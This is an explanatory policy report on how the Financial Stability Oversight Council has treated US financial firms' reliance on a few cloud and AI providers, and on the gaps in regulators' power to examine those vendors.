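# The Financial Stability Oversight Council and financial firms' reliance on a few cloud and AI providers

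## Why does reliance on a few technology vendors concern the Financial Stability Oversight Council?

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC, or the Council) is a group of US financial regulators that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after a financial crisis in which many observers thought gaps between agencies had kept regulators from responding well. One threat it now follows is that banks, credit unions, exchanges and mortgage companies buy their computing, data processing and, increasingly, AI models from the same few technology companies. For years the Council has asked Congress to let more regulators examine those companies. In December 2025 it kept that request for the housing finance regulator but dropped it for the credit union regulator.

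The Council has 15 members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). The ten voting members are the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the Council; an independent insurance expert, whom the President appoints; and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). Three state regulators and the directors of two Treasury offices are nonvoting members. In practice the chair sets the agenda, so the Council's priorities tend to change with the Treasury Secretary.

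The Dodd-Frank Act gives the Council three purposes: to identify risks to US financial stability, to promote market discipline by ending any expectation that the government will cover the losses of large firms' shareholders and creditors, and to respond to emerging threats. The risks include those from the failure or ongoing activities of large financial companies and those that "could arise outside the financial services marketplace." A cloud company's breakdown would belong to the second group.

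The Council's power to act on such a risk is much narrower. It monitors risks and recommends action to its member agencies or to Congress, but it is not a regulator and cannot impose requirements on banks or cloud companies. The Congressional Research Service noted in November 2025 that the Council had used its formal power to recommend reforms to agencies only once, for money market funds in 2012, and that Congress had acted on none of the Council's recommendations. In limited cases, the Council can also designate a nonbank financial company or a payment or clearing system for stricter federal oversight.

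### How one vendor's failure spreads

A third-party service provider, or vendor, is an outside company that performs a service for a financial firm. Concentration risk is the danger that many firms stop working at the same time because they rely on the same few vendors. The harm would depend largely on substitutability, which is how quickly and cheaply a firm can replace a failed vendor. A bank can change its stationery supplier in an afternoon, but moving a payments system to another cloud can take months or years. Engineers have written the software around one provider's databases and security tools, and the bank has to move and check all its records.

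Suppose several large banks run their payments software in the same group of data centers, and the data centers fail one morning. None of the banks can switch providers that day. They may still receive money from other banks but cannot send any, so cash builds up at these banks and other banks have less. Banks fund much of what they pay out during a day from what they receive, so even banks with no technical fault start to hold back payments when they are unsure when money will arrive. A firm that would normally borrow to cover the gap may be unable to deliver the collateral or confirm the trade. If the disruption lasts, customers who cannot see their balances begin to doubt whether their bank is sound, and some withdraw money from banks that are working normally.

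In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report first published in 2020, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee modeled the wholesale payments network. They estimated that if any one of the five most active US banks could not send payments, the effects would reach 38 percent of the network on average. They also warned that shared vendors add to the danger by connecting banks that are otherwise unrelated. The estimate assumes that the bank stays impaired for a whole day, and it does not measure how often that would happen.

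The Office of Financial Research (OFR), the Treasury office that supplies the Council with data and analysis, views vendors similarly. The OFR's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) calls them "a locus of vulnerability," partly because problems can spread to, from and across their customers. A later OFR summary, *Calm Markets and Underlying Risks* (2026), names vendors and financial market utilities (the systems that transfer, clear or settle transactions) as two potential points of failure, and warns that a large enough disruption could cause investors to lose confidence in institutions.

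### An outage: Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The clearest recent example of an ordinary outage began at 2:48 a.m. Eastern time on October 20, 2025, in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider. In its post-event summary, Amazon traced the outage to the software that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database service. One copy of a program replaced a newer list of addresses with an out-of-date one, and a second copy then deleted the out-of-date list during a routine clean-up. This left the database with no address, and engineers had to fix the problem by hand.

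Amazon restored the database in just under three hours, before US stock markets opened. But other AWS services depended on it, and the backlog kept customers from reliably starting new servers until late afternoon. Amazon says the event ended at 5:20 p.m., about fourteen and a half hours after it began. Users of the payment app Venmo, the broker Robinhood and the crypto exchange Coinbase had problems, as did customers of Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland in Britain, although the fault was across the Atlantic.

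However, servers that were already running kept working, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still reach those copies, which updated with some delay. US stock exchanges traded that day. The outage interrupted services but did not lead to the later steps in the chain above. It was short, it damaged few if any records, and firms with a working arrangement in a second region could switch to it.

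An earlier failure had shown that vendors other than cloud companies can also cause widespread disruption. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines one at a time, which took some organizations days.

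### Attacks and shared models

According to the OFR, operational disruptions spread through financial networks, while cyber events can also spread through information networks. When a cloud region goes down, other firms suffer because payments do not arrive. An attacker inside a vendor may also be able to use the vendor's access to enter its customers' systems. Recovering from a cyberattack is also harder than recovering from an outage, because a bank has to establish that its records are still correct before other firms will reconnect to it.

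This scenario most worried Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that the G20 created after the 2008 crisis. In August 2026 he warned ministers and central bankers that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk," according to the FSB's summary of Bailey (2026), *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) quotes more of the letter. Bailey wrote that trouble is more likely to spread through the whole financial system because so many firms rely on "highly concentrated" vendors, and he asked firms to prepare to restore critical systems from "bare metal," meaning on blank machines. Martin compares this with a worst case in Britain's National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite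 the data on financial firms' hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and large numbers of people might stop trusting their account balances and withdraw their money.

A shared AI model can cause disruption while every system is running as designed, so a backup data center is no help. In a speech on November 16, 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to the same news in the same way, and that a flaw common to those models, or manipulated inputs, could then disrupt markets broadly (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). Barr added that AI agents might notice signs of strain at a bank and move customers' deposits automatically, leaving the bank and its regulators less time to react. Having a second model may not help much if its developers trained it on similar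 data.

This danger still lies mostly in the future. Barr said that traders did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that 5 percent of asset managers in a 2026 survey gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), cited the survey in September.

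### Several AI vendors, one cloud

AI adds layers to the dependence. The bottom layer is specialized chips, supplied mainly by Nvidia. Cloud companies install the chips in data centers and rent out the computing power. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other companies build on. The top layer is the application that a bank's staff use, such as a tool that flags suspicious payments.

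A bank usually contracts with vendors at the top layer, which sell finished applications. It might buy fraud detection from one company, a customer service assistant from another and a coding tool from a third. Two of these products may send their queries to the same foundation model, and all three may run in the same cloud region, so that one failure there stops all of them. The bank cannot tell this from its contracts unless the vendors disclose their suppliers. The effect of a disruption also depends on the layer where it occurs. A cloud outage stops the service at once, whereas a chip shortage mainly limits how much capacity anyone can add.

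Choosing direct vendors more carefully does little about the scarcity of suppliers further down the chain. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* reports that the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group that includes UK financial leaders, found that concentration "arises from underlying characteristics of AI provision," especially in models and computing, where there can be few alternatives. Firms can also lose access without any technical fault. In June 2026, a US export-control directive covering two advanced models led their provider to suspend access, and European users abruptly lost both. According to The Brussels Times' report on Lagarde's speech, the provider restored one model weeks later, while the other remained open only to organizations that the US administration had vetted.

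Banks and asset managers use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. The ECB paper *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, November 18, 2026) finds that shared technology can expose them to common risks even when they use it for different tasks (reported in EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026). The paper also finds that they are exposed indirectly, through borrowers and other companies whose businesses AI is changing. Its recommendations include better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

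The data are thin. Perhaps the most useful figures specific to finance come from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which asked UK firms to name the providers they used for AI. The three most common cloud providers accounted for 73 percent of cloud provider mentions, and the three most common model providers accounted for 44 percent of model provider mentions. These shares do not measure spending or how much critical work would stop if one provider failed, and the market has changed a great deal in the two years since the survey. There seems to be no public US equivalent.

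Newer figures measure AI use and perceived risk rather than reliance on a few vendors. Lagarde says nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI, but that figure doesn't show which companies supply it. In the Federal Reserve's November 2026 survey of its contacts, 87 percent named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that they worried about cyberattacks, complicated AI financing and a fall in share prices if AI earnings slow, so the 87 percent figure is weak evidence of concern about vendors in particular.

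### Are large clouds safer than what they replace?

There is a serious case that concentration makes finance safer. A large cloud company can afford security teams, spare capacity and distant backup sites that a community bank cannot. It may also get privileged access to the newest AI models for its own defense, as the ECB itself says in Wendelborn (2026), *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, summarized in EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026). Only about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks originated with vendors. Most major incidents had limited impact, and none has become systemic in the euro area. No vendor failure has yet caused a systemic event in US finance either.

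Much of this can be true and still leave the Council's question open, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 banks each have their own data center, which fails one day in a hundred, independently of the others. On an average day, one bank is down and 99 are working. If they all move to a single cloud that fails one day in a thousand, each bank fails a tenth as often, but all 100 fail together about once every three years. Real clouds fail by region and by service, so the actual contrast is less stark. Still, a bank that looks only at its own reliability has good reason to move, even though others bear part of the harm from a shared failure. *Cyber Vulnerabilities at Large US Financial Institutions and Their Third-Party Service Providers* (Chang, Dice and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that managing cyber risk means addressing the links between institutions as well as the weaknesses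 of each.

Firms have mostly been through short outages that left data intact, so the clean record is reassuring about those but much weaker evidence about a long outage or an attack that corrupts records at several banks. AI may also be increasing the risk. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU's nearest counterpart to the Council, expects frontier models to uncover more critical flaws and leave firms less time to patch them. It extends this warning to vendors that many firms share. The ESRB estimates that the time between a first exploit and widespread automated attacks could shrink from weeks to hours. As of September 1, 2026, however, Martin reported more patches from companies such as Microsoft but no widespread exploitation of the flaws they fixed.

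## What has the Council said about cloud and AI vendors, and how has its view changed?

The Council was concerned about vendors before generative AI. According to FSOC's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), it had asked Congress every year since 2015 for wider powers to examine them, and the risks had grown in the meantime. The 2015 request does not establish that the Council was already worried about many firms relying on the same few vendors, since a regulator can want to inspect a vendor for many reasons. It clearly had that worry by 2022, because its annual report for that year warned of concentrated dependency on a few providers.

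Much of the early work dealt with cloud computing. A 2023 Treasury study of cloud adoption in finance listed six challenges. Two came from the small number of suppliers: its possible effect on the market, and its effect on financial firms' position in contract negotiations. In May 2023 the Treasury formed the Cloud Executive Steering Group, made up of regulators and industry leaders, to address the study's findings. A year later the Treasury published a common vocabulary for cloud services, partly so that firms and regulators could identify critical dependencies. The group was still working on concentration when the 2024 report came out.

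In its December 2023 annual report, the Council first named the use of AI in financial services as a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that could turn a shock into wider disruption. One reason was reliance on third-party vendors. In June 2024, the Council held a conference on AI and financial stability with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Janet Yellen, then Treasury Secretary, said there that concentration among the companies that develop models, supply data and provide cloud services could add to the risks that firms already faced from vendors. Her list extended beyond the vendors that banks sign contracts with to other layers of the AI supply chain.

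People from more than 75 organizations attended, and many wanted precautions proportionate to the risk. That year a staff committee of the Council convened an AI working group to follow developments and judge whether oversight was keeping up. The group also talked through a hypothetical scenario.

The Council's 2024 report gives its fullest account of the problem. It identified vulnerabilities in 14 areas, with separate sections on AI and third-party service providers. In the AI section, the Council warned that if many firms use the same few vendors, a mistaken assumption or an error in one product could spread through the financial system. It said small banks and credit unions were most at risk because they often lack the expertise to check what they buy. It added that concentration is hard to detect because the sources of complex AI systems are not always clear.

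The section on service providers used the CrowdStrike failure to illustrate a similar point about software. Some financial firms had the faulty update on their own machines, but many lost services because a vendor's Windows computers crashed. Regulators call this fourth-party risk, because the vendor is the third party and the vendor's supplier is the fourth. A bank with no CrowdStrike contract could still have lost the use of its cash machines or trading software.

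### What changed in the 2025 report

A year later the Council had a new chair, Scott Bessent, and almost all its members were new. Of the ten officials who signed the 2024 report, only Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, also signed FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). The new report set out four priorities: the market for Treasury securities, cyber risk, bank supervision and AI. It no longer gave vendors a separate section and instead covered them in the one on cyber risk.

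| Subject | FSOC, 2024 | FSOC, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from relying on vendors | May "introduce new risks or amplify existing ones" | May "present elevated risks if not appropriately managed" |
| Small firms' difficulties | Little bargaining power, few resources for checking vendors, less ability to replace them | Little bargaining power and few resources for checking vendors |
| Regulators' knowledge of shared vendors | "Low visibility" | No comment in the cyber or AI section |
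| Concentration among AI vendors | Could lead to herding and contagion | No comment in the cyber or AI section |

In 2025 the Council repeated part of its earlier warning, that an incident at a significant vendor could affect many firms and their customers, particularly where there was "limited substitutability." It listed cloud services and AI among the things firms increasingly buy from outside, and it wanted supervisors to have the tools to oversee the resulting risks.

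However, limited substitutability is only part of concentration risk. A bank may depend on a specialist vendor that it could not replace for a year, but if no other bank uses that vendor, problems there may well affect only that bank. A supervisor can find that dependence by reading one bank's contracts, but finding concentration requires comparing many banks' contracts and then tracing the vendors' own suppliers. The 2024 report described this difficulty, but the 2025 sections on cyber risk and AI do not.

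The move to the cyber section also matters because the examples there are attacks and fraud: ransomware, state hackers, floods of malicious traffic, and stolen digital assets. The section omits the Amazon outage, which a software fault caused seven weeks before the Council approved the report. A discussion of cyberattacks also has no obvious place for the other danger the Council described in 2024, in which a shared AI product works as designed and leads many firms into the same mistake.

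The AI section, "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Promote Financial Stability," is mostly about benefits. It cites estimates that generative AI raises workers' productivity by 12 to 56 percent, and describes how lenders could use AI to assess people with little credit history. In one passage on dependence on vendors, the Council says small firms can gain expertise by working with technology companies but do not completely control the tools they get that way. The risks the Council wants agencies to monitor are misuse by malicious actors, national security, cyber risk and "other unanticipated risks," along with the high share prices of AI companies and the effects of AI on jobs, households and the economy. Vendor concentration is not on that list, and it is hard to count it as unanticipated because the Council had described it a year earlier.

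None of this proves that the Council had decided the risk was smaller, and the report offers no evidence that firms had become less dependent on a few vendors. FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) for December 11 contains the closest thing to an explanation, recording Bessent's complaint that past reports had treated almost every sector, major market and major institution as a vulnerability. He had a point, since a list of 14 areas does little to help agencies decide what to do first, but a shorter list also implies that the omitted areas can wait.

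### Bessent's argument and the objections to it

Bessent made a broader case in the letter that opens the 2025 report. He noted that the Dodd-Frank Act never defined financial stability and that regulators had traditionally looked for weaknesses that could interrupt credit, payments or access to cash. He called that work important but insufficient, because stability also depends on economic growth and economic security. When incomes grow, debts shrink relative to earnings and fewer borrowers default. Regulators usually assess the cost of each new rule in isolation and rarely add up the burden of all of them. If that total burden slows growth, it weakens the stability the rules are meant to protect. He used "economic security" to mean that the country can produce what it needs and reliably obtain the rest from abroad.

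At the December meeting he applied this to AI. He said "a short-sighted focus on safety at all costs" could keep financial firms from getting the full benefit of the technology, and he urged agencies to eliminate rules that discourage experiments with it.

Better Markets, an advocacy group that favors stricter financial regulation, replied in *Financial Stability Oversight Council Policies Will Harm the Economy and Financial System* (2026) that the Council was ignoring its core mission. It argued that deregulation produces short-lived booms that hurt ordinary households when they end. Its evidence concerns bank capital, hedge fund borrowing and consumer protection, so it bears on vendors only indirectly. Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had already told the December meeting that the focus on growth would not diminish the Council's monitoring.

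The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability and Economic Growth* (2026) gives each side some support. It notes that rapid growth preceded the crashes of 1929 and 2008. It describes the Council under Bessent as more "hands off", with a narrower annual report, a smaller budget and, as of February 2026, no reports on particular stability topics. It also says that badly designed regulation can increase risk, for instance by pushing all firms toward the same exposures. Vendor rules could do the same if the cost of vetting a supplier led every small bank to choose one of the same three large ones.

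The argument that economic growth supports financial stability looks weak when applied to cloud and AI vendors. Growth helps borrowers repay their loans and profitable banks absorb losses, but a bank with plenty of capital still cannot send payments while its cloud provider is down. Growth that comes from rapid adoption of a few AI products could even make banks more dependent on those vendors. Economic security is a more promising basis for addressing this dependence, because a country that wants reliable access to critical resources has reason to ask how many companies supply its banks with computing power. The Council has not yet said publicly that it will apply economic security in this way.

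### The AI Working Group and the roundtables

The Council now does its AI work mainly through its Artificial Intelligence Working Group. In his letter, Bessent calls the group new, although the 2024 staff group had the same name. At the December meeting, Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the Council's work, gave the group three objectives: to help member agencies use AI in their own supervision, to identify rules that impede responsible use of AI by financial firms, and to assess what AI investment and adoption mean for financial stability. The first two promote adoption, whereas the 2024 group concentrated on monitoring and oversight.

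Any work on vendor concentration would come under the stability objective. Skinner's examples of issues under that objective included a mismatch between investment in AI and its adoption, the integrity of markets, effects on jobs, and dependencies in credit, energy and supply chains. Supply chains could cover cloud services and foundation models, but the minutes do not explicitly include them.

The Council and the Treasury's AI office also held four roundtables between March and May 2026 with senior figures from banks, asset managers, insurers, technology firms and regulators. The Treasury published a short summary of each, without attributing comments to particular firms. Vendors came up most on April 27, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Roundtable on Cybersecurity and Risk Management* (2026). Several firms said vendors may start using AI without telling them. Participants asked regulators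 to clarify what they expect of firms when the risks lie with fourth and fifth parties, which firms largely cannot control. They also suggested common standards and certification for AI supply chains.

Participants in the other sessions made scattered requests. The U.S. Treasury's *Roundtable on Strategy and Governance* (2026) reports that some participants wanted regulators to update their expectations about vendor risk, including who is accountable along a supply chain that depends on other countries. Participants also argued that failing to adopt AI can threaten financial stability, because criminals and hostile states will use it anyway. The U.S. Treasury's *Roundtable on Value Generation and Efficiency* (2026) records interest in April in standards for dealings between financial firms and vendors, and in using AI to monitor vendors.

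The May 19 session was about financial stability, so it was the natural place to discuss what happens when many firms share a supplier. The U.S. Treasury's *Roundtable on Financial Stability and Economic Security* (2026) mentions "energy and hardware chokepoints" but not concentration among cloud or model providers. Most of its summary concerns growth, jobs and the burden of regulation. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, said at the session that newly revised guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models was not intended to cover generative or agentic AI.

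The summaries are brief, and participants may have discussed more than the Treasury published. They mostly cover two problems that individual firms face: how to learn what a vendor is doing and whom to hold responsible. Solving these problems would give regulators better information, but a bank can know everything about its own vendors without knowing how many of its competitors use them.

FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2026) for March 25 show that staff discussed hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, as borrowers rather than as vendors. These companies had mostly paid for data centers with their own cash but might be starting to use more debt. A staff committee recommended monitoring that debt, including obligations that may not be fully visible on their balance sheets. These companies also run banks' systems, so financial trouble at one could hurt its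 lenders and its customers at the same time.

### Preparing for a vendor to fail

The Council's work on crisis preparedness comes closer to the original concern. Under the December 2025 plan, a new staff program helps agencies prepare for cyberattacks on financial firms and market infrastructure, or for "disruptions at critical service providers," a phrase broad enough to include an accidental cloud outage. The program builds on a tabletop exercise the Council had run with the Treasury's cybersecurity office, in which officials talked through their decisions in an imagined emergency.

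Little has been published about what followed. Staff briefed members in May 2026 on preparations for a crisis in critical market infrastructure, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on May 6, 2026* (2026). In July, members heard about another tabletop exercise, on geopolitical risk. The published accounts of the 2026 meetings do not describe an exercise in which a cloud or AI provider fails.

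Bessent seems to have become more worried about AI during the spring. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reported in June that advanced models had heightened banks' fears of an outage that would leave them struggling to send money. The Council's older warnings about vendors described much the same danger, but the Council has not yet publicly changed its position on vendors.

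On July 15, members received a briefing on the working group and all four roundtables, and discussed plans for the 2026 annual report. The U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026) gives no findings about vendors. At the next meeting, on September 29, members reviewed financial and technological innovation as part of their regular monitoring, but Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) lists no separate item on AI. The Council approved its last three annual reports in December, but as of December 5, 2026, there was no sign that it had approved the next one, so the 2025 wording remains its most recent formal statement on vendors.

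## Which regulators can examine vendors, and what has the Council asked Congress to change?

A federal regulator's power to inspect a cloud or AI company's work for a financial firm depends mainly on the type of financial firm. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) can examine services that vendors perform for the banks they supervise. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) have no equivalent power, even when a vendor provides the same service to the firms they supervise as it does to banks.

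### How the Bank Service Company Act works

The bank regulators' power to examine vendors comes from the Bank Service Company Act, which Congress passed in 1962, when small banks were starting to share computers. The Act covers back-office work such as posting deposits, calculating interest and preparing statements, along with "any other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions." Later amendments added most other services a bank could perform for itself, apart from taking deposits. The agencies treat data processing, online banking and cloud computing as covered services, and an AI model that scores loan applications would fit the Act's language fairly easily.

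When a bank has someone else perform one of these services, "by contract or otherwise," its regulator may examine and regulate the work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify the regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or starting the service, whichever comes first.

The power attaches to the service and not to the whole company. An OCC examiner can ask how Amazon backs up a bank's payment records, but the Act does not make the OCC the supervisor of Amazon's cloud business. It is less clear how far down the supply chain an examiner can go. If a bank buys a fraud-detection tool and the toolmaker rents a foundation model from another developer, "or otherwise" arguably covers the developer too, even though the bank has no contract with it. (Title VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act deals separately with vendors to designated clearing systems.)

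Many vendors serve banks with different regulators, so the agencies examine the largest vendors jointly through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body in which federal and state regulators agree on common examination standards. Examiners work from a shared handbook, and FFIEC's *Administrative Guidelines* (2012) bar the agencies from charging the vendor for the examination.

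The agencies have the clearest enforcement powers over companies that banks own, because Congress placed those companies under the same enforcement law as banks. The Act also lets them regulate the services an independent vendor provides to banks and issue orders to the vendor. They can also pursue a contractor that knowingly or recklessly takes part in an unsafe practice that harms a bank. In 2013 the three agencies reached a formal agreement with Jack Henry & Associates, a large supplier of bank software, after Hurricane Sandy disrupted one of its processing centers. The company agreed to improve its disaster recovery, so the case did not test what the agencies could impose on a vendor that refused.

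The regulator more often acts against the bank. In 2019, a hacker took data on about 100 million people from Capital One's systems on Amazon's cloud. The OCC fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud, but did not fine Amazon.

Little is public about examinations of cloud companies, partly because the findings are confidential. The best-documented case is an April 2019 visit by examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond to an Amazon facility in Virginia. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon escorted the examiners and showed them some documents on its own laptops, but did not let them take anything away. At a bank, examiners can generally demand the records they want. The visit shows that the Federal Reserve had begun to use its examination power on the largest cloud company, but it does not show that the examiners could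 see very much.

More recently, regulators have concentrated on core providers, the companies that run a bank's main ledger of accounts. Hudson Cook's *OCC Requests Feedback on Community Banks’ Engagement* cites a survey in which the three largest served more than 70 percent of depository institutions in 2022. The OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025) asked small banks about their dealings with these companies, and also about cloud and AI suppliers. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) list an interagency statement of September 11 on supervising some core providers' services to community banks. High exit fees are one reason for the concern. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) points out that an exit plan does little to help a bank that cannot leave its provider.

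### What the FHFA and the NCUA lack

The FHFA supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which back about half of US home mortgages, and the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to banks and credit unions. It can examine these firms and order them to manage their vendors better. But it cannot use the Bank Service Company Act to examine the vendors themselves, because the Act covers services to banks and similar depository institutions.

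Congress feared in 1998 that computers would misread the year 2000, so it passed the Examination Parity and Year 2000 Readiness for Financial Institutions Act. The law added section 206A to the Federal Credit Union Act, letting the NCUA examine credit unions' vendors on much the same terms as bank regulators. Subsection (f) ended that power on December 31, 2001, and Congress has not renewed it.

Both agencies can still act against a contractor that knowingly or recklessly takes part in serious misconduct, but this power does little to help them find a weak backup system before it fails. The NCUA has told Congress that it can examine vendors only with their permission and that vendors can reject its recommendations.

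Suppose one vendor runs important software for a national bank, a credit union and Fannie Mae. The three regulators would have different powers over it:

| Customer | Regulator | Can the regulator inspect the vendor's work? | What can the regulator order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | Yes, for services to the bank | The bank to fix the problem or change vendors; the vendor to correct the service, within limits that remain largely untested |
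| Credit union | NCUA | Only if the vendor agrees, in the contract or when asked | The credit union to fix the problem or change vendors |
| Fannie Mae | FHFA | Only if the vendor agrees, in the contract or when asked | Fannie Mae to fix the problem or change vendors |

If OCC examiners find that the vendor's backup site is too small, the vendor will probably enlarge it for everyone, and the other two customers will benefit without their regulators doing anything. But the vendor may keep the credit union on a separate, older system. The OCC has no clear basis for examining that system, so the NCUA has to rely on whatever inspection rights the credit union negotiated. The NCUA could order the credit union to leave the vendor, but members would depend on the old system until the move was complete.

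Fannie Mae is a larger customer and can bargain for better terms. The FHFA, its conservator since 2008, can also tell it how to use its contract rights, but this power does not oblige a vendor to accept anything beyond the contract.

### The Council's request and the 2025 change

By 2024 the Council was asking Congress to give the NCUA, the FHFA and "other relevant agencies" adequate powers to examine and take enforcement action against vendors that deal with the firms they regulate, according to Markets Media. The phrase "other relevant agencies" could include the securities and derivatives regulators. Todd Harper, then the NCUA's chairman, said the request had covered his agency since it was first made in 2015 (NCUA 2024). The Council put more emphasis on regulatory gaps and new legislation in 2024 than in 2023, according to American Banker's *FSOC flags commercial real estate, cyber and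 stablecoins*.

In December 2025 the Council kept the request only for the FHFA. It explained in endnote 30 of the annual report that the NCUA had concluded it "may have sufficient authority to monitor these risks" through information-sharing agreements. The Council did not say which agencies had signed the agreements or which vendors they covered.

The NCUA's leadership had changed since the earlier requests. In April 2025 President Trump fired Harper and Tanya Otsuka, the two Democrats on its three-member board. That left Kyle Hauptman, a Republican, as chairman and only member, according to Regulatory Report's *NCUA announces 2026 leadership team list* (2026). So the agency's new position was in effect Hauptman's alone, and he also signed the Council's report. Hauptman (2026), in *Oversight of Prudential Regulators*, told a House committee in June that he would stay until the Senate confirmed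 a successor, and that Trump had nominated John Crews to the board.

### Can information sharing replace examination?

The NCUA belongs to the FFIEC alongside the bank regulators, so it has a natural way to get their findings. This may be useful when a large core provider serves both banks and credit unions. If a bank regulator learns that the provider is slow to fix security flaws, the NCUA can ask each credit union that uses the provider how it is handling the problem. Sharing findings takes little effort and spares the vendor a second examination. The NCUA's membership might also explain why the Council treated it differently from the FHFA, which is not an FFIEC member, though the Council did not give that reason.

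But an agreement between two agencies does not give either of them new power over a vendor. The NCUA still cannot send in its own examiners, choose what they look at, or order the vendor to fix problems. If no other regulator has examined a vendor, there is no report to share. This is most likely for vendors that serve mainly credit unions. Some state regulators can examine vendors and could fill part of the gap.

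The Council's wording is consistent with these limits. It mentioned authority to "monitor" risks, whereas it had previously asked for powers to examine and enforce. It also wrote "may have", which is weaker than a finding that the agreements are enough. Information sharing therefore looks like a reasonable way to avoid duplicating bank regulators' examinations of vendors, but a poor substitute for examining the vendors they don't already cover.

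### The case for the power, and the Ongoing Operations attack

Democrats and Republicans have both supported restoring the power. Harper, a Democrat, argued in *NCUA has a regulatory blind spot; Congress must act to eliminate it* that cyber risk had grown sharply since the power expired. Four former NCUA chairs, two of them Republicans, sent Congress a similar request, according to The League Insider's *Former NCUA Chairs Join Push for Third-Party Vendor Authority*. They stressed how much credit unions now rely on vendors for data processing, payments and mobile banking. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, recommended in 2015 that Congress consider giving the NCUA the power. It repeated the recommendation in a May 2025 report on AI in finance, seven months before the Council dropped its own request. The NCUA's inspector general also supported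 the power in 2020.

According to NCUA figures from 2022, the five largest core processors served credit unions that held about 87 percent of the industry's assets. This is strong evidence of concentration but weaker evidence for giving the NCUA power to examine vendors, because some of the largest processors, including Fiserv and Jack Henry, also serve banks and bank regulators already examine them. A better measure would be the share of assets at credit unions whose critical vendors no federal regulator examines, but the NCUA does not appear to have published that figure.

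Supporters' best example is the ransomware attack of November 26, 2023, on Ongoing Operations, a vendor that specialized in credit unions and hosted their computer systems. About 60 credit unions had outages. The attack also affected FedComp, which processed data for credit unions, a fourth-party problem of the kind the Council described in 2024. Harper later said that an incident at a core service provider in late 2023, apparently this one, had disrupted basic services for members in 40 states. Even so, the 60 were little more than 1 percent of US credit unions, and the attack did not threaten the financial system.

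The power to examine vendors might not have prevented the attack. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont reported that the company had not installed a fix for a known flaw in its Citrix network equipment. Citrix had released the fix less than seven weeks before the attack. Examiners typically visit a vendor every few years, so the NCUA would have needed luck to catch the omission in that window. An earlier examination might have found that the company was generally slow to install fixes or had weak backups, and the NCUA could have pressed it to improve. That might have shortened the outage even if the attackers had still got in.

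The power would probably have made more difference after the attack. The NCUA could have demanded the company's records, found out which credit unions depended on it directly or through another vendor, and required changes before the next attack. Similarly, bank regulators had the power to examine Jack Henry before the hurricane. The outage happened anyway, but the agencies then obtained specific repairs through an agreement with the company.

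In a newer case, an overheated data center took 23 credit unions offline in September 2026 (Pape, 2026, *Overheated data center knocked 23 credit unions offline*), nine months after the Council published the NCUA's view that it might not need the power to examine vendors. A periodic examination is more likely to catch problems with cooling and backup sites than a recent software flaw, because those problems may persist for years.

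### Cost, duplication and scope

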